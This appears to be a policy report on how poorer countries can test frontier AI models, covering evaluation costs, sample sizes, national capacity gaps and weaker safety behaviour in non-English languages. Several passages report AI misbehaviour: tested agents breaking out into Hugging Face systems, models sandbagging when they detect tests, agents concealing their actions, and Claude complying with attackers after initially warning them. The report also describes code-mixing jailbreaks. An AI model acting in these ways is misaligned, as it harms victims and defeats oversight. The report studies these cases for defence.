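Saturation matters less to the health ministry than to people who want to know which of two excellent models is better, or how fast the best models are improving. The ministry would welcome a chatbot that scored almost perfectly on a hard test of medical safety, as long as it had not memorised the answers. New questions from local doctors, in local languages, are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

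Writing the tests is still skilled work, and the ministry may want someone else to do it. Thurnherr and colleagues describe four arrangements: a public institute writes the tests, an institute and contractors write them together, an outside group writes them with a grant, or the AI company writes them. The first two need an institute. A ministry could instead give a grant to a university, but it would have to be able to judge the resulting tests. The company has the most expertise and usually the lowest costs, but it has an interest in passing. Commercial evaluators can have a milder version of this conflict if they rely on AI companies for future business.

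### Drawing out the model's real ability

A model may fail a task because it can't do it, or because the tester gave it too little time, the wrong tools or only one try. Evaluators call the work of ruling out the second explanation "elicitation".

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how the number of tokens a model may use affects its test results. (A token is a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the token.) They tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. In the main experiment, they let models submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was right.

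The effect varied widely by subject. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score, though this figure is rough because it is based on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, a higher token limit also added about 12 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points.

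Cyber test results are particularly sensitive to how many tokens a model can use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a trial in which models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. A tester with little money could report in good faith that a model is harmless when a richer attacker could use it to do harm.

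The health ministry can mostly avoid this problem. The HealthBench result suggests that long runs add little to medical answers. Repeated tries raised the score by about 14 points when answers were marked pass or fail, but McFadyen and colleagues gave the model credit for its best answer. A patient can't tell which of several answers is best, so for the clinics the first answer is the one to test. Elicitation matters much more for misuse, where the user has a goal and can keep trying.

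### Running the tests and grading the answers

One competent programmer with an account and a payment card can write a short program to run a set of questions through a chatbot. AISI provides a free framework for this, Inspect AI, which McFadyen and colleagues used.

Testing an agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, is much more demanding. The agent needs an environment to act in, such as a mock company network, and evaluators have to keep it from reaching systems outside. The UN Scientific Panel notes that realistic environments cost more to build than a quiz and that few organisations have invested enough in them. Open environments are scarce. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced what it calls the first open infrastructure with several practice ranges, comprising 15 real web applications and 8 business-like networks with 156 internal machines. During the tests, AI systems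 found previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular software, so even a practice range can produce dangerous information.

Even the best-resourced companies can fail to contain the AI agents they test. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) draws the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The Panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. If OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a test, a ministry with an ordinary IT department should probably not run dangerous agent tests on its own.

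Grading, by contrast, is harder for medical advice than for a cyber test. A program can do most of the grading in a cyber test by checking whether the model reached the target, but someone has to read medical advice. For HealthBench, doctors wrote a marking scheme for each conversation, and McFadyen and colleagues had another AI model apply it. If no such scheme exists in the patients' languages, the ministry needs clinicians who can read each language and agree on what counts as dangerous.

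### How many prompts ten languages need

Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of its answers in one language and 8% in another. Over 100,000 consultations that is 3,000 additional dangerous answers, so the ministry would want to know. A small test could easily miss the gap, or find one that is only luck. The standard formula for the number of prompts needed in each language is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

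where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the languages do not really differ. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.05 and 0.08, the first part comes to 7.84, the bracket to 0.1211 and the bottom line to 0.0009. The answer is about 1,055 prompts per language, or 10,550 for ten languages.

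At five minutes per answer, grading would take about 880 hours, or 22 weeks of full-time work for one person. If a developer allowed only a week before release, the ministry would need 22 graders. It would need six with the EU's 20 business days.

Running the model costs less than paying people to grade its answers. *TraceBench* (2026) lists prices from August 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If each prompt had 500 tokens and each answer 1,000, the whole test would cost about $343. On MiniMax M2.7, a cheaper Chinese model, it would cost about $14. If GPT-5.5 also used 4,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, its cost would rise to around $1,600. Graders would cost $4,400 even at $5 an hour, and doctors cost more than that.

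The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the difference. To tell 5% from 6%, the ministry would need more than 8,000 prompts per language, whereas about 140 are enough to tell 5% from 15%. At 140 prompts per language, ten languages would take roughly 115 hours of grading, or three weeks for one person. A poor ministry should probably start by looking for the worst failures, which are the most urgent and take the least work to find.

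The figure of 1,055 is also somewhat low. If the ministry compares nine languages with a tenth, it has nine chances of a false alarm. Keeping the overall risk at 5% with the simplest correction raises the requirement to about 1,750 prompts per language and 1,460 hours. But the ministry can usually use fewer prompts if it translates the same questions into every language and compares the answers question by question.

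An AI grader could remove most of the labour. In *FutureSim* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, a cheap model checked more than 10,000 answers for less than $50. But it only had to decide whether an answer matched a known outcome, which is easier than deciding whether medical advice is dangerous. An AI grader may also be worse in some languages. If it wrongly marks 3% of safe answers as dangerous in one language, a true failure rate of 5% will look like almost 8%, an error as large as the difference the ministry set out to find. Clinicians would therefore have to check a sample in each language. Checking 100 answers in each would take about 83 hours, and that sample would be enough to expose a bad grader but not to certify a very good one.

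### What agent tests cost

The table compares the ten-language example with published costs for agents. The costs come from *CFAgentBench* (2026), on construction finance; *EarlyEval* (2026), on cheaper ways to test agents; *EarthVerse* (2026), on earth science; AISI; and Bowley's blog post *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (2026), which gives a figure from AISI's cyber range study.

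| Test | Cost of using the model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10,550 medical prompts in ten languages | $14 to $343, without long reasoning | Calculation above |
| 40 finance tasks, five times each | $1 to $3 for open-weight models, an estimated $12 to $57 for Claude models | *CFAgentBench* |
| One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs | Several hundred dollars | *EarlyEval* |
| One pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds images | More than $2,200 for the costliest of three models | *EarlyEval* |
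| One earth-science benchmark | $43 to $3,272, depending on the model | *EarthVerse* |
| One attempt at one cyber task, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most | AISI |
| One attempt at the 32-step network attack, 100 million tokens | About $80 for Claude Opus 4.6 | Bowley |

(The *EarthVerse* totals may be too high. They apply one price to all tokens, and for GPT-5.5 it is the price that *TraceBench* lists for output, which is six times the price of input.)

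A single attempt shows little about what a model can do, because agents are inconsistent. Bowley reports that Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps in its best run and 11 in its worst. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 cyber tasks with five attempts at each, which would cost about $3,550 per model at AISI's average of $10 per attempt. Bowley roughly extrapolates that one attempt by Mythos, a more expensive model, would cost $880, so ten would cost nearly $9,000.

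*The Price of Progress* (2025) calls such costs prohibitive for independent and academic testers, and mentions one team that spent $5,000 testing GPT-4 with long documents. These costs are a serious obstacle for a university department in a poor country, particularly if it needs dozens of runs to get a test working, but much less of one for a ministry about to sign a national contract.

*EarlyEval* proposes that testers save money by stopping a run as soon as its outcome looks predictable. On three benchmarks, this method preserved agents' scores and rankings while using far fewer tokens. However, none of the three was a dedicated test of cyberattacks, where AISI found that some successes come very late. Stopping early could miss such successes, so it is risky when deciding whether a model is dangerous, though it is reasonable when choosing office software.

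Even the most expensive test in the table costs less than a few months of a specialist's salary in a rich country, so token prices don't explain why most countries can't assess frontier models. The larger obstacles are finding people who can design the test, securing a safe place to run it, and spending the time it takes to win a developer's trust.

### Interpreting the result and acting on it

A test that finds no dangerous answers can still mislead. If 100 prompts produce none, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, which at a busy clinic means a dangerous answer every day or two. The ministry needs a statistician to estimate how much the test could have missed. Of the skills the ministry lacks, this is probably the easiest to get from a university.

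Some models also seem to detect when they are being tested. The UN Scientific Panel warns that a model could use this to deceive testers by doing worse on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, with or without instructions from someone. Researchers can look for signs of dishonesty inside the model, but for a closed model they need deeper access than companies usually give. The danger is smaller for the clinics, because a doctor's question about a feverish child looks much like a parent's, which gives the model little sign that it is being tested.

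Then someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. The Panel notes that developers set their own thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities, and nobody outside verifies them. For medical advice, it is sensible to compare the model with what patients would get otherwise. An 8% rate of dangerous answers may be intolerable in a city hospital but an improvement in a district with no doctor. The ministry is better placed than any foreign laboratory to make this judgement, although it may first have to measure how well its own clinics perform.

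If the ministry is buying the chatbot, it can respond to the test result by refusing the contract, allowing the chatbot only in the languages in which it passed, or making payment conditional on a fix and a second test. If the ministry is not the customer and people already use the chatbot on their own phones, it can do little more than warn them.

The result also goes out of date because developers update their models, and a new version may fail where the old one passed. The ministry can reuse its prompts, but someone must grade the new answers, and the prompts become less reliable if they leak. The UN Scientific Panel recommends following systems after release through incident reports and data on how people use them, but notes that developers have no common standard for analysing usage without invading privacy. Clinics can start with a form on which nurses record bad advice. The form will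 miss mistakes that nobody notices, but it requires no access agreement or specialised chips.

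## Which capacities developing countries lack, and how much

A ministry that wants to test a chatbot for its clinics needs a programmer, some clinicians, a statistician and a modest budget. The best-known figures on national AI capacity mainly cover chips and models instead, because these are easier to count than people. They show huge gaps between countries, but the largest gaps are not always the ones that matter most for safety.

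### Computing power and models

The UN Scientific Panel gives these figures for 2025:

| | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

A cluster is a large group of AI chips that work together. The computing figures cover public and private clusters and assign each one to the country where it is located, so if a Kenyan company rents chips in the United States over the internet, those chips count toward the American share. The figures leave out clusters that their owners have not disclosed. Epoch AI, a research group, published a dataset in 2025 with the same American and Chinese shares, and estimated that it had found only 10–20% of the world's total.

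"Everywhere else" includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so most developing countries share only part of the 10%. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* cites estimates that it hosts less than 1% of supercomputers and 2% of data centres worldwide.

The count of models depends on what its compilers consider notable, and 91% of the models came from the private sector. The count is good evidence of who decides which safeguards a model has, but not of who can test a model. Singapore, for example, imports its frontier models but has a safety institute.

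*Toward an African Agenda* argues that African groups struggle to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models because computing power is scarce. This is true of studying the internals of a large open-weight model, which they have to run on their own or rented chips. A closed model runs on the developer's chips, and testers pay by the token. For the tests that a poor country's government is most likely to need, a lack of chips is therefore a smaller obstacle than the global figures suggest.

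### Trained staff

Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* lists skilled researchers, evidence about AI's local effects, evaluation platforms and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as parts of capacity. Most of these depend on people, who are hard to count because job titles don't reliably show who has the skills. An official with the title "statistician" may be able to design a good test that many people with "AI" in their title could not.

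The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* describes a survey of 60 economies in which governments reported skills, data quality and oversight as persistent barriers to their use of AI. The UN Scientific Panel finds that most governments of advanced economies are also short of technical staff.

Programmers are less scarce. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that middle-income countries are only slightly behind high-income ones in AI-related activity on GitHub, the main website where programmers share code. But it finds that demand for new AI skills is highly concentrated in a few advanced countries, and that the United States still dominates in attracting the best AI researchers. Many developing countries seem to have people who could learn to test AI models, but few employers who would pay them to do it.

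Some researchers from developing countries move abroad, as the UN Scientific Panel's membership illustrates. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries, and at least four of those eight have made careers at universities in Europe or North America: Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie in Canada, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zurich, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso at the University of Luxembourg. Eight people are far too few to estimate an emigration rate, and leading scientists move more than others in their field.

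Emigrants can also keep helping the countries they left. *Toward an African Agenda*, which Bissyandé co-wrote, says that experts in the diaspora, universities and civil society do much of the research and policy work on AI safety in Africa. But someone in Luxembourg can't easily spend a week in Ouagadougou helping a ministry decide whether to sign a contract.

### Strategies and laws

Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to a UN trade and development count that the Panel cites, though governments are writing more. *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026) reports that Kenya's strategy and roadmap for 2025–2030 promise data centres, computing platforms and datasets for training local models, and more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027.

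The Global Index on Responsible AI, a project of the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, tracks which responsible-AI topics national frameworks cover. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports figures from the 2026 edition. Since the first edition, the average number of topics covered has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. The South's average grew faster in percentage terms, by 88% against 35%, but the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

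Much of this growth is in non-binding documents, which make up 78% of the index's framework cases in the South, compared with 42% in the North. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) adds that in Africa, 79.5% of the index's AI governance indicators have no legal framework. Non-binding guidance can be a sensible choice for a country that could not enforce a law, so these percentages measure legal coverage better than they measure safety.

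A strategy is also weak evidence that a government can carry it out. South Africa's cabinet approved a draft AI policy that the government later withdrew over invented citations. At least six of the draft's 67 references cited academic works that did not exist, according to acts.co.za's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026). Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, admitted that the department had missed them and called it "a major embarrassment". The government formally withdrew the draft on 12 June, according to ITWeb (2026).

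Nobody checked the 67 references, although this very simple evaluation of an AI system's output takes perhaps a day and no special equipment. South Africa has plenty of people who could have done it, so the missing capacity in this case was a procedure for checking them. Rich countries make the same mistake. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with invented references.

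### Incident response teams

Incident response teams investigate cyberattacks and get systems working again. According to the *World Development Report 2026*, high-income countries host more than 500 such teams, while only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the leading international association in the field. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited these figures slightly differently before the Bridgetown summit, saying that high-income countries have 500 teams and low-income countries have six, as Global Issues reported.

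Those six countries might have more than six teams between them, and other low-income countries might have teams outside FIRST. The World Bank classes about 26 countries as low-income, so nearly a quarter of them have a recognised team. High-income countries average about six teams each. Many teams in FIRST belong to banks and technology companies, not governments.

This is still a serious gap, but "low-income" is a much narrower category than "developing". India, Kenya, Brazil and Fiji are all middle-income, so the figure of six doesn't apply to any of them.

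### What the African survey counted

*Toward an African Agenda*, which 25 researchers and practitioners published in August 2025, states that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed "any concrete activity" on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. Several of the paper's authors also produced the index, which looked for three kinds of evidence in each country:

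- government frameworks, such as a policy that mentions safe AI
- government actions
- work by non-state actors, such as universities and charities

A country counted if it had evidence of any one of these three. Eleven of the 41 African countries in the index (26.8%) did, and only Kenya had all three.

Some of this evidence is not very "concrete". Kenya's digital masterplan, for example, calls for a future AI plan to ensure that systems are safe, and for more research on making them reliable. A country could also count because of a charity's work, even if its government had done nothing. On the other hand, the researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, so they missed everything governments did after the Bletchley summit, including South Africa's 2024 policy framework. The figure gives only a rough picture of Africa before most governments anywhere had begun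 to work on AI safety.

The same paper found that no African state hosted a dedicated AI safety institute. Several newer bodies come close:

- In November 2025, the Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town launched an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. It is a university laboratory.
- In June 2026, Rwanda approved a National AI Agency. Whitehead (2026), in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, describes it as the country's first institution dedicated entirely to AI, which is a much broader job than safety testing.
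- On 27 October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority and a partner, AICE Africa, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence.

Eswatini's centre is the strongest candidate because a state body leads it and it is meant to assess AI systems. However, allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that its testing laboratory is still a proposal. The centre will begin by modernising the standards authority, partly with a new AI platform for certification and inspection. It may later certify AI systems if it obtains validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

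The August 2025 finding seems to hold in substance. Eswatini has a centre with "AI safety" in its name, but no African state is yet known to have a working public body that tests AI models.

### Training programmes and who pays for them

Africans who want to work on AI safety can now train without leaving the continent. Cecil Abungu, lead author of the CIGI paper on highly capable AI, founded the ILINA Program in Nairobi, which trains African researchers and publishes their work. In 2024, ILINA published a critique of the African Union's AI strategy by G. Chege, who questioned whether its safety proposals were concrete. *Toward an African Agenda* cites the critique in concluding that the strategy puts little emphasis on technical safety measures. This small programme has influenced the debate, though through policy analysis rather than model testing.

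Also in Nairobi, the African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS) has opened an AI institute. Science Africa's *ACTS Launches AI Institute to Lead Responsible Innovation* describes a first phase, in 2025 and 2026, devoted to governance and capacity building. The institute also plans to set up expert groups on AI risks and hold an annual safety conference. In South Africa, the hub in Cape Town does research, and the non-profit AI Safety South Africa runs courses for people who want to enter the field.

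The two larger projects share two funders, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) names both as supporters of the hub. ACTS's *Africa Marks a Historic Step towards Ethical AI Development* names them, along with Sweden's aid agency, as supporters of the programme behind the ACTS institute.

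There might be much less research without foreign money, which does not make the work worse but does make it fragile. Britain is cutting its aid budget from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027, and a decision made in London for domestic reasons could affect projects in Nairobi and Cape Town at the same time. Grants also tend to pay for fellowships and conferences, which are temporary. Graduates of these programmes who want jobs testing AI models will still find more openings in London than in Nairobi.

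### How the gaps feed one another

Suppose a government hires five good evaluators. The most interesting work in their field involves unreleased models, but developers prefer to give access to groups with secure premises and a record of good work. The new team has neither, so it tests products already on the market. After two years, its two best members leave for better-paid jobs at an institute or company abroad. The remaining three spend their time recruiting, and the team never builds the record it needs to get access.

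The UN Scientific Panel also says, more generally, that countries without their own AI infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing talent, as well as opportunities to help develop important technologies and influence standards.

Free testing tools still require staff. Anyone can download Inspect AI, the British institute's testing framework, but it will go unused unless it is somebody's job to learn it, write questions for it and keep it running.

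The same is true of agreements with developers. In September 2026, Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration on cooperation in responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). If such an agreement ever led to an offer of early access to a model, Kenya might have only about a week to test it, as other outside evaluators have had. Without a team that had already written its tests, Kenya could not use that time.

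Permanent jobs for evaluators are probably the best place to start. Even a small team with secure salaries can use free tools to test products already on sale, publish what it finds and gradually earn developers' trust. A government that buys chips first may have nobody to use them for safety work. Very small countries, where one resignation could close the team, would do better to share evaluators with their neighbours.

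### India, Kenya, Brazil and Fiji

India has the most capacity of the four. Its public AI programme offers researchers and start-ups 38,000 graphics processors at subsidised prices, and its safety institute divides its work among universities and other partners. That number of processors is modest by the standards of frontier developers. Colossus, a single data centre in Memphis that belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 200,000 such chips in 2025. India has enough computing power and engineers to test almost any model it can access, but not to rival the companies that build the most capable ones.

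Kenya has more diplomatic than technical capacity. It can make proposals at international meetings on AI safety but would have more trouble bringing its own test results. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, although it had no institute. India and Brazil were not founding members. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the network's launch in 2024. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Thigo was describing Kenya's work on an AI safety declaration with countries including Australia and Britain, with a particular focus on protecting children.

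Brazil has money and a regulator that uses its powers. In July 2024, the government announced a four-year AI plan worth 23 billion reais, then about $4 billion, including a supercomputer meant to be among the world's five most powerful. That month, the data protection authority issued its order against Meta's AI training, which it lifted at the end of August after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. The authority could act on Meta's published privacy policy without testing a model. A regulator that suspects a chatbot of giving dangerous medical advice has no such document and would need to test the chatbot.

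Fiji's main limit is its population of fewer than a million. A doctor or network engineer who moves into AI testing leaves their old field short-staffed. More money would help less than it would in Kenya, because even a well-paid specialist would have few colleagues and too few systems to test. Small states can also depend on foreign help. When hackers knocked out the government network in nearby Vanuatu in November 2022, officials worked with pen, paper and private email accounts for about a month while Australian specialists helped restore the network.

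The four countries therefore need different kinds of help. India would benefit immediately from earlier access to models, whereas Kenya would first need a permanent team. Brazil already has a working regulator and could add testers to it. Fiji would benefit most from having someone in a neighbouring country it could reliably call.

### One AI-assisted attack, from break-in to recovery

In December 2025, hackers began using Anthropic's model Claude to attack Mexican government agencies. They stole 150 gigabytes of data, according to the World Bank, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, voter records, civil registry files and government employees' credentials. (Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the taxpayer records presumably include companies, people who have died and duplicates.)

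The attack went on for about a month. Claude at first warned the user about apparently malicious requests, but later complied. An Israeli company, Gambit Security, uncovered the theft and published its findings in February 2026. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access to its systems, and the state of Jalisco denied a breach of its systems. The company may have been wrong about these two victims. If it was right, they could not detect the breaches in their own networks even after someone told them where to look.

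Anthropic banned the accounts involved. This was useful, but a developer cannot ban attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines. A ban also doesn't repair the victim's systems. Someone there has to disconnect the affected computers, cancel the stolen credentials, search the logs for other ways in and fix the flaws that the attackers used. This takes people who know the network well, and they have less time than they used to. The World Bank reports that finding an unknown flaw and writing code to exploit it once took days, and that AI can cut this to a few minutes. A team that works only office hours might not notice an overnight attack until morning.

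The last stage is recovery, which can take years. An agency can't replace millions of people's birth dates and tax histories the way it can replace a password, so criminals can go on using the records for fraud long after the agency has secured its network.

Mexico already had incident teams in FIRST, so a lack of teams does not fully explain its losses. Well-equipped governments miss intruders too. Hackers were inside the network of the US government's personnel office for about a year before officials discovered them in 2015, and they took the records of 21.5 million people.

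Rich governments can more easily pay for the consequences of a cyberattack. After hackers stole the data of about 22 million people from the United States government, it signed a contract worth about $133 million to protect them against identity theft, or roughly $6 each. At the same price, protecting 100 million Mexicans would cost more than $600 million. After a ransomware attack in 2022 that did not depend on AI, Costa Rica had to declare a national emergency and accept help from the United States, Spain and private companies. A second group of hackers struck its public health system six weeks after the first attack, while the government was still recovering.

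## Why AI safeguards work less well in many languages

A government that cannot test AI models itself has to rely on the safeguards developers build into them, which tend to work best in English. A model that refuses to write abuse about an ethnic group in English may write it in Yoruba, or it may misinterpret the request and produce harmless nonsense. Researchers who study safety across languages spend much of their effort telling these two outcomes apart.

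*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) cites early tests in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Those models are long out of date, but the causes of the gap remain.

### How safeguards weaken outside English

A model learns a language from text, and most languages have very little text online. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* counts more than 6,000 of the world's 7,000 or so living languages as digitally disadvantaged, meaning mainstream devices, operating systems and browsers do not support them. People who cannot easily type their language produce little online text in it that could be used to train a model.

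The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text exists in it. Telugu, spoken in southern India, has roughly as many native speakers as French. But French makes up 4.3% of the pages in a recent edition of Common Crawl, a huge web archive that developers use to train AI models, while *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) classes Telugu as low-resource.

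Developers do most of their safety training in English. They give the model examples of harmful requests and reward it for refusing them, but only part of what it learns carries over to other languages. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reports a similar problem with facts. When researchers corrected a fact inside a model in English, the correction often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. This is only indirect evidence about safeguards, because correcting a fact is different from teaching a refusal, but it is a reason for companies to check whether a fault they fixed in English remains in other languages.

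The problem is made worse by software that splits words into more pieces in some languages than in others. This software cuts text into tokens before a model reads it, choosing the pieces by how often they occur in a sample of text. A common English word is usually one token, whereas a Telugu word with the same meaning may become several fragments that mean little on their own. Long conversations in such languages therefore reach the model's length limit sooner, and users who pay by the token pay more for the same question. The effect on safeguards is hard to isolate because the languages that split badly are mostly the ones that also lack training text.

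Many companies also run separate filters that look for harmful requests and answers. These filters are usually AI models themselves and have the same weakness. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark in ten African languages, tests whether a model can tell when a chatbot's replies break a stated policy, using conversations based on questions from local experts. Anyanwu and colleagues report that one model's F1 score fell from 36.94 out of 100 in English to 1.41 in African-language testing. F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. This is an extreme case, since the model already did poorly in English. Models with broad training did better on the benchmark than models built specifically for safety.

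People in multilingual countries often mix languages within a sentence, and safeguards work poorly on such text. Banerjee and colleagues report that models complied with about 9% of harmful requests in plain English but about 69% when the same requests mixed languages, and over 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. They think the mixture draws the model's attention away from the words that signal danger. They also found the weakness in messages that ordinary users had written. This finding matters more than the exact percentages, because using English words is a normal part of speech for Hindi speakers.

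Some harms are visible only to local readers. A model can write polite, fluent text that insults a community or takes sides in a local dispute, and a grader abroad will see nothing wrong. Banerjee and colleagues describe a test covering 11 cultures and 11 subjects, including migration, religion and corruption. In that test, small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard measures of toxic language still gave answers that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful.

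*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* is a short synthesis of four earlier papers by the same group, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. One of the four introduced XThreatBench, a set of 3,150 harmful and borderline prompts in ten languages, and used it to test only openly available models. These models gave far more unsafe answers in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. Government testers, who used different prompts and two other models, found a much smaller gap.

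### The joint test by AI safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Teams from eight of its member countries and the EU ran a joint test of safeguards in ten languages. The first account of it, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), appeared in February 2025. Vij and colleagues give the full design:

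- Languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.
- Models: Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), both open-weight. The results call them Model A and Model B without revealing which is which.
- Prompts: 699 in the full English set, of which 251 tried to make the model ignore its instructions (jailbreaking), 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts in all.
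- Graders: a third AI model judged every answer, and people at the institutes then checked its verdicts. Where they disagreed, the human verdict counted.

On average, human graders found 85.1% of Model A's answers acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for Model A and about 14 for Model B.

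In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories, about twice the largest overall gap between English and any other language. So a Kenyan ministry's choice of model could matter more than the general disadvantage of using Kiswahili.

The gap looks small partly because of the languages chosen. French, Japanese and Mandarin have plenty of text, and even Kiswahili and Telugu have far more than most of the world's languages. The sets of prompts also differed, because the Cantonese and Farsi teams translated only part of the material and left out jailbreaking, the category in which models did worst.

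Some models also looked safer than they were because they didn't understand the questions. When asked questions in Telugu, one model answered in English more than 75% of the time, and many answers from both models were harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. The Telugu team thought that a model with so little testing in the language should usually say that it doesn't understand, but the models hardly ever did. Kenya's team, which graded the Kiswahili answers, found some that merely repeated the prompt and others in which the model refused to reveal something but revealed part of it anyway.

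### How far people and the AI judge agreed

The AI judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Japanese has far more training text than Telugu, so lack of text cannot be the whole explanation. Most often, the disagreements arose because the judge rated an answer as acceptable when it began with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

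These percentages overstate how well the judge found unacceptable answers, which is the purpose of a safety test. The Japanese team published a full breakdown for 800 answers, 400 from each model. People found 111 of them unacceptable, and the judge caught only 52 of those. It still agreed with people on nearly 93% of the answers, because most were acceptable and it never marked an acceptable answer as unacceptable.

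Some of the failures the judge missed were subtle. When asked in English about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, a model advised keeping away and telling the authorities, but in Farsi it recommended talking to the neighbour directly. The judge accepted the Farsi answer. It also reached different verdicts on essentially the same story depending on whether the hero had a Western or an Afghan name.

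The human grading had flaws as well. The Japanese graders could see the AI judge's verdict and the name of the model before they decided, which probably pushed their grades closer to the judge's. One person graded all the Telugu answers, and another graded all the Farsi ones. Korea used four reviewers for some answers, and they often disagreed with one another or changed their minds on a second reading. Most of the results also come from one run per language. The exercise is good evidence that automated grading needs human checks, but it gives only a rough ranking of the languages.

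### Yoruba, Pidgin and the danger of half-understanding

Anyanwu and colleagues measured directly whether models understood harmful prompts. They wrote or adapted 400 such prompts in English, more than half of them new and based on Nigerian situations such as election rumours and insults between ethnic groups. They translated the prompts into Yoruba, which has about 42 million speakers, and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that borrows heavily from English. Two native speakers per language judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt, and a third person settled disagreements.

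The table lists the six models in order of how much Yoruba they understood. The other columns show the share of all prompts that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Yoruba prompts understood | Harmful in Yoruba | Harmful in Pidgin | Harmful in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 8% | 1% | 28% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 11% | 46% | 34% |
| Aya 101 | 28% | 25% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 31% | 31% | 16% |
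| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 41% | 23% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 6% | 12% | 13% |

Qwen3 gave almost no harmful answers in Yoruba because it understood almost nothing. GPT-4o mini understood most of the Yoruba prompts and gave harmful answers most often. It refused only 1% of the Yoruba prompts, compared with 47% of the English ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all the Yoruba prompts and refused more than half of them.

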